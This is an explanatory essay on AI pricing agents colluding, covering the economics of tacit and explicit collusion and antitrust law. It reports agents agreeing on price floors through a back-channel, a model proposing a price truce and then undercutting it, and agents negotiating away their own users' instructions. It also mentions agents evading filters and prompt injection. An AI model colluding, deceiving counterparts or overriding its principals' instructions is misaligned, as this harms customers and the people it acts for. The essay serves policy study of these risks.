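# When Communication Between AI Agents Should Be Restricted to Prevent Collusion

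## How communication helps competitors collude

Collusion is coordination that benefits the parties to it at someone else's expense and that the rules of the setting exist to prevent. The best-known form is the cartel, in which competing firms agree to keep prices high. Competition authorities usually build a case against a cartel on evidence that the firms talked. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing actions themselves, now do some of the work that people at firms did. They set prices, bid in auctions, trade, and check one another's work. They too can coordinate to benefit themselves or their owners at the expense of customers, the public or a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for).

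Much communication between AI agents is harmless or useful, so a ban on all of it would be too broad. The practical question is which channels to ban, which to monitor and which to leave open. Writing about firms run by people, Kühn (2001) argued in *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms* that authorities should fight collusion mainly by targeting the types of communication that are particularly likely to facilitate it. Applying that approach to agents requires knowing what communication gives colluders that they would otherwise lack.

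Suppose two online shops buy the same desk lamp for $10 each. A hundred customers a day will pay up to $20 for one, and they buy from whichever shop is cheaper. Each owner has an AI agent set the price and has told it to maximise the shop's profit. If the agents compete, each gains by undercutting the other, until the price is close to $10 and almost no profit is left. If both hold the price at $20, the shops share $1,000 a day in profit. When the agents can message each other, one proposes $20 and the other accepts. Customers then pay almost twice as much as they would under competition, although neither owner told the agents to collude.

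Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a very similar game. Researchers put between three and eight agents in a market, gave them identical wholesale prices and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on price floors. After the researchers removed all direct messaging, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

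The agents with the back-channel coordinated explicitly, meaning that they communicated to express or seek a common plan. The agents with only the listings board coordinated tacitly, meaning that each observed and anticipated the others' actions without exchanging assurances. Antitrust law distinguishes sharply between the two because courts look for an agreement. Economists look at the outcome, so they consider a given high price equally harmful either way.

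### The agents and the channels between them

Researchers have studied two kinds of agent, which differ in what they can do with a communication channel. A learning agent starts without a strategy and adjusts its actions by trial and error to raise its reward. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and corrects the estimate after seeing the result. For a pricing agent, the situation might be last period's prices, the action a new price, and the reward the period's profit. Such an agent cannot propose anything in words, but the survey *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that Q-learning sellers have still arrived at high prices in simulations.

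A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model reads instructions and data in text and chooses actions. It can write and understand proposals, and it can send them through any text field that a rival will read.

A channel is any route by which one agent's information or intentions can reach another. Five situations cover most of the cases that matter for policy:

- No channel beyond the market itself. The agents exchange no messages and react only to the prices and sales that trading reveals.
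- Private messages, which competitors can read and customers cannot.
- Public signals, such as an announced price rise, or a price that an agent posts for its rivals to notice.
- Exchanged data, for example each shop's sales, costs or planned discounts.
- Shared software or models, where competitors buy their pricing from the same supplier or run their agents on the same underlying model.

### When a high price can last

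Suppose both lamp shops charge $20. An agent that cuts its price to $19.99 wins all hundred customers and earns $999 that day, instead of the $500 it would earn by staying at $20. If the shops competed only once, nothing would deter an agent from making that cut. Collusion therefore depends on repeated competition and the prospect that rivals will respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

Economists have a standard model of this, which Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out for the European Commission. There are n equal sellers of the same product with the same unit cost. At the collusive price they earn a total profit of π per period, so each earns π/n. A seller values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars now. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower when interest rates are high or when the market may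 not last. A seller that keeps to the collusive price for ever can expect

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts by a cent takes practically the whole of π. It goes on doing so for k periods, counting the one in which it first cuts. Then the others detect the cut and price competitively from that point on, which leaves everyone with nothing. The cheat's total is

π × (1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) = π(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ).

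Keeping to the price is worthwhile if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Both contain π and 1 − δ, which cancel, and what remains is 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This condition combines two cases that Ivaldi and colleagues derive separately, one with n sellers who respond immediately and one with two sellers who respond after a delay.

With two sellers, the right-hand side is 0.5. Suppose δ is 0.9. If a price cut goes unanswered for six periods, the left-hand side is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and collusion survives. At seven periods it is about 0.48, and collusion fails. For each lamp shop, holding the price is worth $5,000, while cheating is worth about $4,690 if it lasts six days and about $5,220 if it lasts seven.

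More sellers tighten the condition from both sides. Each one's share of the collusive profit shrinks, while the prize for undercutting remains the whole market. With δ still at 0.9, the tolerable delay falls quickly:

| Sellers | δ^k must be at least | Longest delay that collusion survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period |
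| 11 | 0.91 | none |

Ivaldi and colleagues point out that collusion is easier when sellers can adjust their prices often, because they can retaliate quickly against a rival that undercuts them. They give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to make its auctions larger and less frequent. Sellers then had more to gain from undercutting in each auction, and their rivals had to wait longer to retaliate. Pricing agents have the opposite effect because they shorten that wait. If an agent checks a rival's website every hour, the rival gets up to an hour of extra sales from undercutting, compared with up to a week if a manager reviews prices weekly.

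The model is deliberately simple. New entrants, swings in demand and differences in cost make collusion harder to sustain than the condition implies, while steady growth in demand makes it easier.

### What messages add and what prices can do alone

The condition shows whether sellers have reason to keep a high price once they reach it, but not how they reach it or which price they settle on. Because π cancels out, two shops that can sustain $20 can also sustain $19 or $14. Charging $10 forever is also an equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by being the only one to change strategy.

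Communication does not obviously change any of this. Messages between colluders are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, observe that the set of equilibria is therefore often the same whether or not firms communicate, even though competition law treats communication as central. The OECD background paper *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. Through Press Announcements)* (2012) explains that colluding firms have to agree on a common policy, monitor whether the others follow it, and enforce it. Agreeing requires both finding a policy and believing that the others will follow it, so communication could help in four ways.

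Communication helps competitors choose one outcome among the many that would be stable. If the lamp shops start at $10 and one agent moves to $20 alone, it sells nothing until the other follows. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point to the high cost of such miscoordination when they consider why firms do not simply collude in silence. A message lets the agents coordinate without a run of expensive experiments. Sellers can also coordinate through prices alone when there is an obvious target, such as the well-known top price of a single standard product, because one seller can lead and the rest follow. This works badly when products differ. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would breach a tacit understanding, which sellers cannot determine from prices alone.

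Sellers have even more trouble using prices to divide up a market. A seller with a share s of the collusive profit will keep colluding only if δ^k ≥ 1 − s. At δ = 0.9, a seller with 40% tolerates a delay of four periods, while a seller with half tolerates six, so somebody has to settle the shares. In Anthropic's game, the agent that warned against a price war also offered, in the same message, to coordinate which seller would cover which niche.

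Communication can also give assurance. Both agents may see that $20 is the best price for them but not charge it because each is unsure the other will. A promise helps only if keeping it is in the agent's interest. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of simulated businesses, had three language models run competing vending machines. In an episode that Reece (2026) relays from TechCrunch, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If the cheapest machine wins every customer, this cut lowers Sol's profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 but raises its share of sales from a third to all of them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across all runs, Anthropic's Opus 5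 broke 11 price truces, GPT two and Kimi one.

When the repeated-game condition fails, a seller can promise to hold prices just to undercut a rival who believes it. When the condition holds, the promise removes a doubt that might have kept both sellers at the competitive price. A record of past prices can build the same confidence more slowly, and is harder to fake because each period at the high price means giving up the profit from undercutting.

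Of the tasks involved in collusion, detecting cheating requires messages the least when prices are public, because a listings board shows a price cut as soon as it happens. When discounts are private, a seller sees only its own sales and cannot tell whether a bad day means that a rival cheated or that demand was low. Ivaldi and colleagues model a market in which demand disappears with some probability in each period. Two sellers must start a price war after every period without sales, or cheating would go unpunished. Even if these wars last forever, which is the strongest deterrent in this model, sellers with δ = 0.9 can sustain collusion only if the chance of demand disappearing in a given period is below about 44%, and some wars will start even though nobody cheated. This uncertainty gives colluders a motive to exchange sales figures. Spector (2015), in *Facilitating collusion by exchanging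 non-verifiable sales reports*, notes that a number of collusive agreements have involved exchanges of self-reported sales data.

Finally, colluders need to agree on how to punish firms that break the agreement. The simplest punishment, a return to competitive pricing, needs no discussion, because each seller would do it anyway once it stopped expecting restraint from the others. But a permanent price war hurts every seller, including any that cut a price by mistake. Colluders may prefer a short war at prices below the normal competitive level, or a punishment aimed at one firm. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of a targeted company. Such a scheme takes planning, because the colluders must settle who provides the ships and who bears the losses. A price cut can punish a rival, but it doesn't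 convey the reason for the punishment or the terms on which it will end, and the rival may mistake it for renewed competition.

Fonseca and Normann tested how communication affects collusion in an experiment with 168 students at the University of Exeter. The students played sellers in markets of two, four, six or eight, setting prices from 0 to 100 for 300 simulated customers who bought from the cheapest seller. Most groups played at least 20 rounds in silence, then a second series of rounds with a minute of free typed chat before each one. Chat raised profits in markets of every size. The gain was largest in medium-sized markets, plausibly because pairs already did fairly well without it. After the twentieth round, the game continued each time with probability 5/6. Treated as a discount factor, this probability (about 0.83) is too low for eight sellers to sustain collusion, even if they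 punish a price cut in the very next round, but eight sellers still earned more when they could chat. The students used the chat to mediate conflicts as well as to coordinate prices.

In one set of four-seller markets, the researchers reversed the order, allowing chat first and then switching it off. Prices stayed collusive afterwards. This finding rests on six markets of students, so it is weak evidence about software, but it fits the analysis. Sellers need to choose a price and reassure each other only once. After that, public prices are enough to enforce the arrangement, so collusion may continue if a regulator closes the channel late.

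### Measuring collusion, and why a high price does not prove it

Experiments on pricing agents need a scale that allows comparison between markets. The usual one is the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what sellers earn when each maximises its own profit in a single period, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices. Suppose the two lamp shops are in different parts of town. Some customers prefer the nearer shop, so the two still earn a combined $200 a day when they compete. A monopolist would earn $1,000. If the shops earn $760, then Δ = (760 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.7, which means they have captured 70% of the extra profit that perfect collusion could add. Δ is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit, and a price war can push it below 0. Because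 Δ measures profit, it can mislead about price. Agents that price above the monopoly level lose enough sales to reduce their profit, so Δ falls even though customers pay more.

A researcher running a simulation sets the demand and cost functions and can calculate both benchmarks exactly, but an authority studying a real market has to estimate them. It can therefore easily misidentify a supracompetitive price, which is one above the single-period competitive level. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that prices in a concentrated market can exceed cost through "individual rivalry" alone, with each firm responding to the market in its own interest without coordinating. Chassang and Ortner cite research suggesting that markups grew from roughly 20% in the 1980s to 60% four decades later. Proposed explanations include higher fixed costs, regulatory barriers to entry and weaker antitrust enforcement.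 They write that when prices look too high but there is no evidence of a conspiracy, a regulator may have to use other means, such as incentives for new firms to enter.

Software error is another innocent explanation for high prices. In a 2017 speech, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, described two sellers of a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's algorithm roughly matched its rival's price, while the rival's algorithm always charged 27% more than the first. The price rose to $23 million, at which nobody bought the book and neither seller gained. How sellers respond to a price cut is better evidence of collusion than the price level. Colluding sellers retaliate and, if the arrangement survives, return to the high price, whereas an agent that has simply never learned to undercut does not retaliate.

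### Collusion against a shared principal

Agents can collude within a single company as well as in a market. A company may have one agent write code and another review it, and the review is useful only if the reviewer is independent. If both agents are rewarded when a task is marked complete, both can gain by letting faulty work through, which harms the company. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes similar collusion outside the laboratory, in settings that developers had meant to keep independent.

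Such cases have no price and no Δ, and it can be hard to say whether the coordination was harmful at all. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Many runs turned into sabotage. With the Mythos 5 model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in several the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The losers then gave up their own users' instructions. One agent had looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The experiment's rules didn't forbid a settlement, and a contest is plainly better than a fight with malware, but the agents negotiated whose instructions would count without anyone consulting the users. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful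 collusion the boundary problem, and they count it among the open challenges in extending anti-collusion rules from people to AI agents.

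## Where antitrust law draws the line between agreement and parallel conduct

Courts have worked for more than a century on how to distinguish agreement from parallel conduct, because rival firms can have innocent reasons for charging the same price. The answer they settled on depends less on the price than on how the firms arrived at it.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar writing about AI and cartels in 2026, points out that all three require an agreement between two or more independent actors. The owners of the two lamp shops break the law if they promise each other to charge $20, but not if each charges $20 because they expect the other to do the same, even though customers pay the same price in both cases.

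US courts judge agreements in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bid rigging, without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm. Under the rule of reason, they look at the agreement's effects. Chassang and Ortner cite an 1899 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a cartel of pipe makers who had rigged bids, despite their argument that their prices were reasonable. Likewise, the lamp shops could not defend an agreed price of $20 by showing that it was fair. Both tests apply only to agreements, so neither covers two shops that arrive at $20 separately.

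Courts define "agreement" carefully partly because the penalties are severe. Companies face criminal fines of up to $100 million, and sometimes more, and individuals face up to ten years in prison, although prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations. Customers who sue can claim three times their loss.

### Why parallel pricing alone is lawful

The Supreme Court used to separate parallel conduct from agreement less firmly. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter demanding that they restrict rival cinemas, and each copy named all the recipients. The distributors complied. The Court ruled that they had conspired even without an agreement among themselves, because each knew that the letter invited joint action and went along with it. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Court ruled against three cigarette makers that had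 charged nearly identical prices for over a decade, although there was no evidence of an express agreement. *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, observes that the Court's language in these cases implied that parallel conduct could sometimes prove a conspiracy by itself.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954). The Crest, a new suburban cinema six miles from downtown Baltimore, had asked the major distributors one by one for newly released films. All of them refused and kept first runs for eight downtown cinemas. They gave similar reasons: the downtown cinemas would not agree to show a film at the same time as the Crest, and an exclusive run in a suburb would reach too few people. The jury believed them. The Crest argued that the judge should have ruled in its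 favour without sending the case to the jury. The Court disagreed, because the question was whether the refusals came from independent decisions or from an agreement, "tacit or express". A jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but the behaviour is not itself an offence.

"Tacit" has a narrower meaning in antitrust law than in economics. A tacit agreement is one the parties reach without stating it outright, and a court must still find that they reached it. Tacit coordination, in which firms only anticipate each other's actions, does not count as an agreement.

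In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court applied the same distinction at the start of a lawsuit. Customers had sued four regional telephone companies, alleging that they obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territories. The customers also quoted one company's chief executive, who had said that entering another's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court dismissed the complaint, holding that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just facts consistent with one. It was also concerned about the cost of discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents.

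Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for additional facts that suggest parallel conduct came from an agreement. One example is conduct that would harm a firm unless its rivals did the same. Hovenkamp adds that courts can count an exchange of information among competitors as a plus factor, even if the exchange itself is lawful. Both sides in *Twombly* accepted that it would support an inference of conspiracy if several competitors made a complex and unprecedented change in pricing structure at the same time, for no other discernible reason. A court might therefore infer an agreement if both lamp shops replaced their flat price overnight with the same schedule of eleven discounts, but it would have no grounds to if one shop moved to $20 and the other followed the next morning.

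Pricing agents weaken this kind of evidence. An agent can follow a rival within seconds, so near-simultaneous price changes no longer suggest a prior arrangement. Two copies of the same software might also produce the same odd schedule with no contact between them.

In practice, plaintiffs have needed more than plus factors. Chassang and Ortner quote the economist Joseph Harrington's observation that successful cases have almost always included evidence of "an overt act of communication". Plaintiffs often used suspicious prices to persuade a court to open discovery, then looked for the communication in the defendants' files. *Twombly* made it harder to get discovery this way. Two language-model agents that fix a price by exchanging messages may leave a complete written record of their bargain, but a customer who can see only the prices might never get access to it.

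### Concerted practices and market investigations

EU competition law also prohibits agreements between competitors, but adds the broader category of concerted practice. In *SA française des matières colorantes (Francolor) v Commission of the European Communities* (1972), one of several judgments on the *Dyestuffs* cartel, the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" for the risks of competition.

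About ten producers supplied 80% of the market for dyes. Between 1964 and 1967 they raised prices three times, matching one another's percentage increases in each country. In 1964 the producers in Italy followed the first increase within two or three days. They announced the later increases in advance. At a meeting in Basel in August 1967, one producer, Geigy, told its rivals it would raise prices by 8% on 16 October, and the others then announced increases for the same date.

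The Court accepted that any producer may consider its rivals' present and foreseeable conduct when setting prices. But the Court found it hardly conceivable that these firms had all spontaneously raised prices on the same products at the same time, because they had different costs, each made more than a thousand dyes, and prices differed from one country to the next. The advance announcements had removed the uncertainty that would normally make a producer hesitate to raise prices first. They had supplied both the common policy and the assurance described in the previous section.

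The Court later limited what authorities may infer from prices. In the *Wood Pulp* case, the European Commission had found that forty producers and three trade associations concerted their prices. The European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993) established that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation". Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. A European authority with only price data therefore faces much the same obstacle as an American plaintiff.

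Once the authority can show contact between the firms, its task becomes much easier. In *Commission v Anic* (1999), which concerned makers of the plastic polypropylene, the Court listed three elements of a concerted practice: the firms concert with one another, they then act on the market, and the concertation leads to the conduct. The Court presumes the third element if a firm took part in the contacts and stayed in the market, so the firm has to prove that it did not use what it learned. Where the contacts had an anticompetitive object, the authority need not show that prices rose.

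Suppose one lamp-shop owner tells the other, "I'm going to $20 on Monday." The other says nothing, and on Monday both charge $20. An EU authority would not need to find a promise, because the first owner revealed a plan and the second is presumed to have acted on it. An American plaintiff would have to argue that the second owner accepted an invitation by charging the price, as the distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*.

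UK law also prohibits agreements and concerted practices, under the Competition Act 1998. But according to *AI and collusion* (2026), published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the CMA may be able to use a market investigation to remedy problems that arise from coordination, without establishing that the firms reached a common understanding or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. This avoids the hardest question of proof, but a market investigation does not punish an infringement, so the lamp shops would keep their past profits. The CMA would still have to work out a remedy that restored competition.

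### When people agree and software carries out the agreement

The competition-law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke sorted collusion by algorithm into four scenarios. Both the CMA and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) use these scenarios to explain where existing law applies.

| Scenario | What happens | Position under existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree to collude and use software to carry out, monitor or enforce the deal | Clearly unlawful |
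| Hub and spoke | Competitors use the same algorithm or pool of data to set prices | Can be unlawful, depending on what the firms share, know and agree |
| Predictable agent | Each firm's own software follows price rises and punishes price cuts | Lawful unless there is an agreement or concerted practice |
| Digital eye | Software with an instruction to maximise profit learns to coordinate | Unsettled |

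The online poster case is a simple example of the messenger scenario. Two companies, Trod and GB eye, sold licensed sport and entertainment posters on Amazon's UK site. They agreed not to undercut each other, used automatic repricing software to carry this out, and stayed in contact while it ran. In 2016 the CMA found that they had broken the law. Addleshaw Goddard note that the CMA easily fitted the conduct into the existing rules. The software only made the agreement easier to keep. The agreement would have been risky even if the sellers had never carried it out, since the European Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* that failing to implement an anticompetitive clause does not make it lawful.

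### When the agents make the agreement themselves

Suppose instead that the owners of the lamp shops never speak. Each owner tells an agent to maximise profit and gives it an email account for dealing with suppliers. One agent emails the other that it will hold its price at $20 as long as the other does. The other accepts, and both keep to the deal. If two sales managers had exchanged these emails, this would be ordinary price fixing. But nobody at either shop asked for the exchange or knew about it.

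In February 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, publicly posted something close to the first message. Its thread, "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels", drew hundreds of comments from other agents. The agent proposed trading votes on the site and launching a digital token, not fixing prices, so the episode shows only that agents will propose a cartel to strangers. Addleshaw Goddard use it to ask when people should be responsible for what their agents arrange.

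One reason to hold the firms responsible is that the agents' acts are the firms' own. In *Agentic AI*, Prompers, Ford and colleagues quote European Commission guidelines that compare a pricing algorithm to an employee, or to a consultant working under a firm's direction. The guidelines state that "an algorithm remains under the firm's control", so the firm is liable. The comparison fits the lamp shops well because each owner chose the agent, set its goal, gave it the email account and could have switched it off.

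Defendants might reply that an agreement requires a "meeting of the minds", as the US Supreme Court put it in *Twombly*, and that none occurred. A court could avoid debating whether software has a mind by asking what the agents' messages would mean if people had sent them. American commercial law already does something similar. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. If two agents can commit their owners to buying a thousand lamps, it would be strange to hold that they cannot agree on a resale price. Still, contract rules exist to make transactions reliable, and a court may require more before it imposes treble damages. Criminal liability is even less likely, since prosecutors look for intent.

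A firm that rents its agent from a supplier could also argue that it does not control the agent. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about a human contractor, the European Court of Justice held that a firm can be liable for an independent service provider's collusion if the provider was really acting under the firm's direction or control, if the firm knew of the scheme and intended to contribute to it, or if the firm could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk. Prompers and colleagues expect enforcers to ask whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour.

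Owners will find it increasingly hard to claim they could not have foreseen collusion. The agents in Anthropic's market game agreed on price floors even though nobody had told them to collude. The CMA now advises businesses that use language models for pricing to stress-test their prompts and consider adding explicit constraints against collusion. An owner who leaves an agent free to email competitors after such warnings takes a known risk.

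Foreseeability creates a problem, however, because an agreement needs two parties. Suppose the first shop forbade its agent to contact rivals, tested it and filtered its email, but the agent found a way round the filter. The second shop took no precautions. If liability depends on fault, the first shop may be innocent, which leaves the second with nobody to have agreed with. If control is enough, both are liable, despite the first shop's precautions. Prompers and colleagues warn that agents may treat an instruction to obey antitrust law as secondary to their main goal, so such evasion is a realistic possibility. They add that many authorities, including the Commission and the CMA, do not treat a compliance programme as a reason to reduce a fine. Strict liability would at least give owners a reason to close the channel altogether when they can't trust the agent to use it properly.

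Addleshaw Goddard suggest that liability could also arise if the people in charge failed to put safeguards in place. They describe this as new but consistent with existing law on exchanges of sensitive information. Under that law, a firm that receives a competitor's plans can avoid liability by publicly distancing itself from them. In the *Eturas* case (2016), travel agents who used a common booking system could be liable for a cap on discounts if they knew about the cap and had not distanced themselves from it.

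When an agent acts for a firm, it is difficult to decide what the firm knew. If the agent receives a proposal at 3 a.m. and accepts it a few seconds later, no person had a chance to object. A court could treat the agent's knowledge as the firm's, or it could ask whether the firm had set up the agent to refuse such proposals and alert someone. Under the second approach, firms would know what they had to do. It resembles the rules for high-frequency trading, which, Addleshaw Goddard point out, already require firms to keep logs of their algorithms and be able to shut them down.

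Any of these approaches has to account for deception. Prompers and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as white text on a white web page. If one lamp shop secretly plants an instruction to charge $20 and the rival's agent obeys, the rival has been manipulated. If both owners knowingly plant such text to raise each other's prices on a set date, they are colluding. A log of what the agents read and did could look much the same in both cases, so a court would need evidence of what the owners intended.

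In the EU and the UK, an exchange of assurances between agents is probably a concerted practice if the authority can attribute the messages to the firms, because *Anic* lets the authority presume that the firms acted on them. In the United States, a civil claim looks plausible on the same facts.

### The dispute over making communication the test

Attribution matters so much only because courts look for communication when they apply antitrust law, a practice lawyers and economists have debated since the 1960s.

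Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of the agreement requirement in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1962. A firm with few rivals has to consider how they will respond to a change in its price, and Turner saw this as ordinary rational behaviour. He wrote that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy", a sentence the Supreme Court quoted in *Twombly*. His strongest argument was about the remedy, because a court that condemned the behaviour would have to tell the firm what to do instead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, later made the same point by asking how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors" (quoted in Chassang and Ortner).

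For the lamp shops, such an order would mean charging a little over $10. The court would become a price regulator, because it would have to know what the lamps cost, decide how much profit to allow, and revise the price whenever the cost changed. Turner thought that if the problem was serious, it would be better to change the structure of the market, for example by breaking up large firms.

Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1969 that high prices do not follow automatically from having few sellers. Each seller chooses not to undercut the others, on the understanding that they will do the same. Posner compared this to an offer that one party makes and another accepts by acting on it, and argued that it should count as an agreement under the Sherman Act. On this view, a court can award damages instead of setting prices, and sellers will stop colluding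 when it is no longer profitable.

In the lamp shop example, colluding earns each shop $500 a day and costs customers $1,000. Treble damages would be $3,000, or $1,500 per shop, so collusion would stop being profitable once the chance of having to pay exceeded one in three. But Chassang and Ortner report an estimate that treble damages are worth only about as much as single damages, partly because cartels rarely pay interest on old overcharges. Each shop would then risk only the $500 it had gained, and collusion would be profitable unless the shops were certain to lose in court. Damages deter an agent only if its owner responds to the risk, because a penalty left out of a learning agent's reward does not affect what the agent learns.

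A more serious objection to Posner's approach is that an honest seller might not know how to comply. If one lamp shop raises its price to $20, the other may not know whether it can follow. Chassang and Ortner give a precise test, calling a firm competitive if its price maximises its current profit given what its rivals are doing. A shop that matches $20 fails this test, since it could earn more that day by undercutting. But real sellers do not know demand so exactly, and Chassang and Ortner point out that a firm can also fail the test because it made a mistake or misjudged its rivals. Later, as a judge, Posner applied the law as it stood, writing in 2010 that section 1 "does not require sellers to compete" and forbids only agreements not to compete.

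Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that a test based on communication targets the wrong cases. Firms in markets that suit collusion can raise prices with little or no communication, so the law is least likely to catch them where the harm may be greatest. Collusion between firms that need long discussions would often be fragile anyway. The test also distorts the evidence, because the better a market suits collusion, the more easily defendants can claim they had no need to talk. Fonseca and Normann's experiment gives this argument some support, since chat helped pairs of sellers less than medium-sized groups.

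Kaplow replies to Turner that the problem of remedies also arises with ordinary cartels. Courts already estimate what prices would have been without the cartel when they calculate damages. An order to stop talking may also achieve little if prices stay high afterwards, as they did in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. But when a court has proof of a cartel, a poor estimate of the competitive price only makes the damages wrong, whereas the same error can condemn an innocent firm if the estimate decides guilt. Firms that fear this may avoid practices that benefit customers, and Kaplow himself counts this chilling effect among the harms the law should weigh. An advantage of the existing test is that a firm can comply by not discussing prices with its rivals, and can check that its agents don't either.

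Chassang and Ortner note that it is unclear why courts require evidence of communication. Courts may regard the communication itself as the wrong, or they may use the requirement as a safeguard against punishing innocent firms. If it is only a safeguard, better evidence could replace it, and software may provide such evidence.

Courts look for conversations because nobody can inspect the pricing strategy in a manager's head. An authority can, however, inspect a pricing program, or feed it invented prices and see how it responds. In a 2018 article on collusion by autonomous artificial agents, Harrington therefore proposed prohibiting certain pricing rules, above all those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for cuts. A tester could show the lamp agent a rival that drops its price from $20 to $15 for a day and then returns to $20. An agent that maximised each day's profit would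 then charge $19.99 and earn $999 a day. An agent that charged $11 for a week, earning $100 a day, and then returned to exactly $20 would be giving up profit to punish the rival.

Of these proposals, Harrington's is the clearest on remedy and compliance. A court could order the firm to remove or retrain the rule, and the firm could run the test before using the agent. But the test is hard to make reliable. Chassang and Ortner note that complex software is difficult to audit, and they point to Volkswagen, whose cars' software reduced emissions under test conditions but not in normal driving. They also cite research in which rewards and punishments benefit customers, for example by inducing a group of regular suppliers to maintain quality. The CMA notes that language-model agents' pricing in simulations is sensitive to the wording of their prompts, so an agent could pass the test and then behave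 differently after its owner edits a sentence of the prompt.

Hovenkamp would keep the agreement requirement. He argues that the Sherman Act "does not specify who must do the agreeing", so sellers who each promise a software supplier to charge its recommended price can form a cartel without speaking to each other, as plaintiffs alleged in the litigation over RealPage's rental software. But he holds that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. This makes the remedy manageable, because a court can forbid a commitment and a firm knows whether it has made one. It also leaves room for software that only supplies market information, which often helps markets work.

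A reader asked, in reply to Hovenkamp's essay, about companies that tell their agents only to maximise profit, and whose agents then communicate and avoid price competition. The lamp shop owners are in this position, and they have agreed to nothing. Hovenkamp notes that the statute does not specify who must agree, and courts could extend this point to cover the owners by treating each agent as acting for its owner. If courts do not, two agents could lawfully make a written price-fixing agreement of a kind for which two sales managers could go to prison.

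## Agents that reach high prices without exchanging messages

A shop owner who worries about such a bargain can take away the agent's email account. The agent then sees only its own sales and both shops' posted prices. If lamps still end up at $20, there is no agreement for a court to find. Closing a channel removes only the part of the overcharge that depended on it, so how often agents would reach high prices without messages matters for every decision about channels.

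Economists first studied the question with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, before language models could set prices.

### How a Q-learning seller works

The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and each price a that it could charge there. The number is its current estimate of all the profit it will earn from now on if it charges a today and prices as well as it can afterwards. In each period the agent observes the situation, for example the prices that both shops charged yesterday, and picks a price, experimenting less often as training goes on. It then earns a profit π, observes the new situation, s′, and corrects the number for the price it has just charged:

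Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The right-hand side replaces the old number. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much one experience changes the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The last term is the highest number in the table for the new situation, so it represents the agent's expected earnings from then on.

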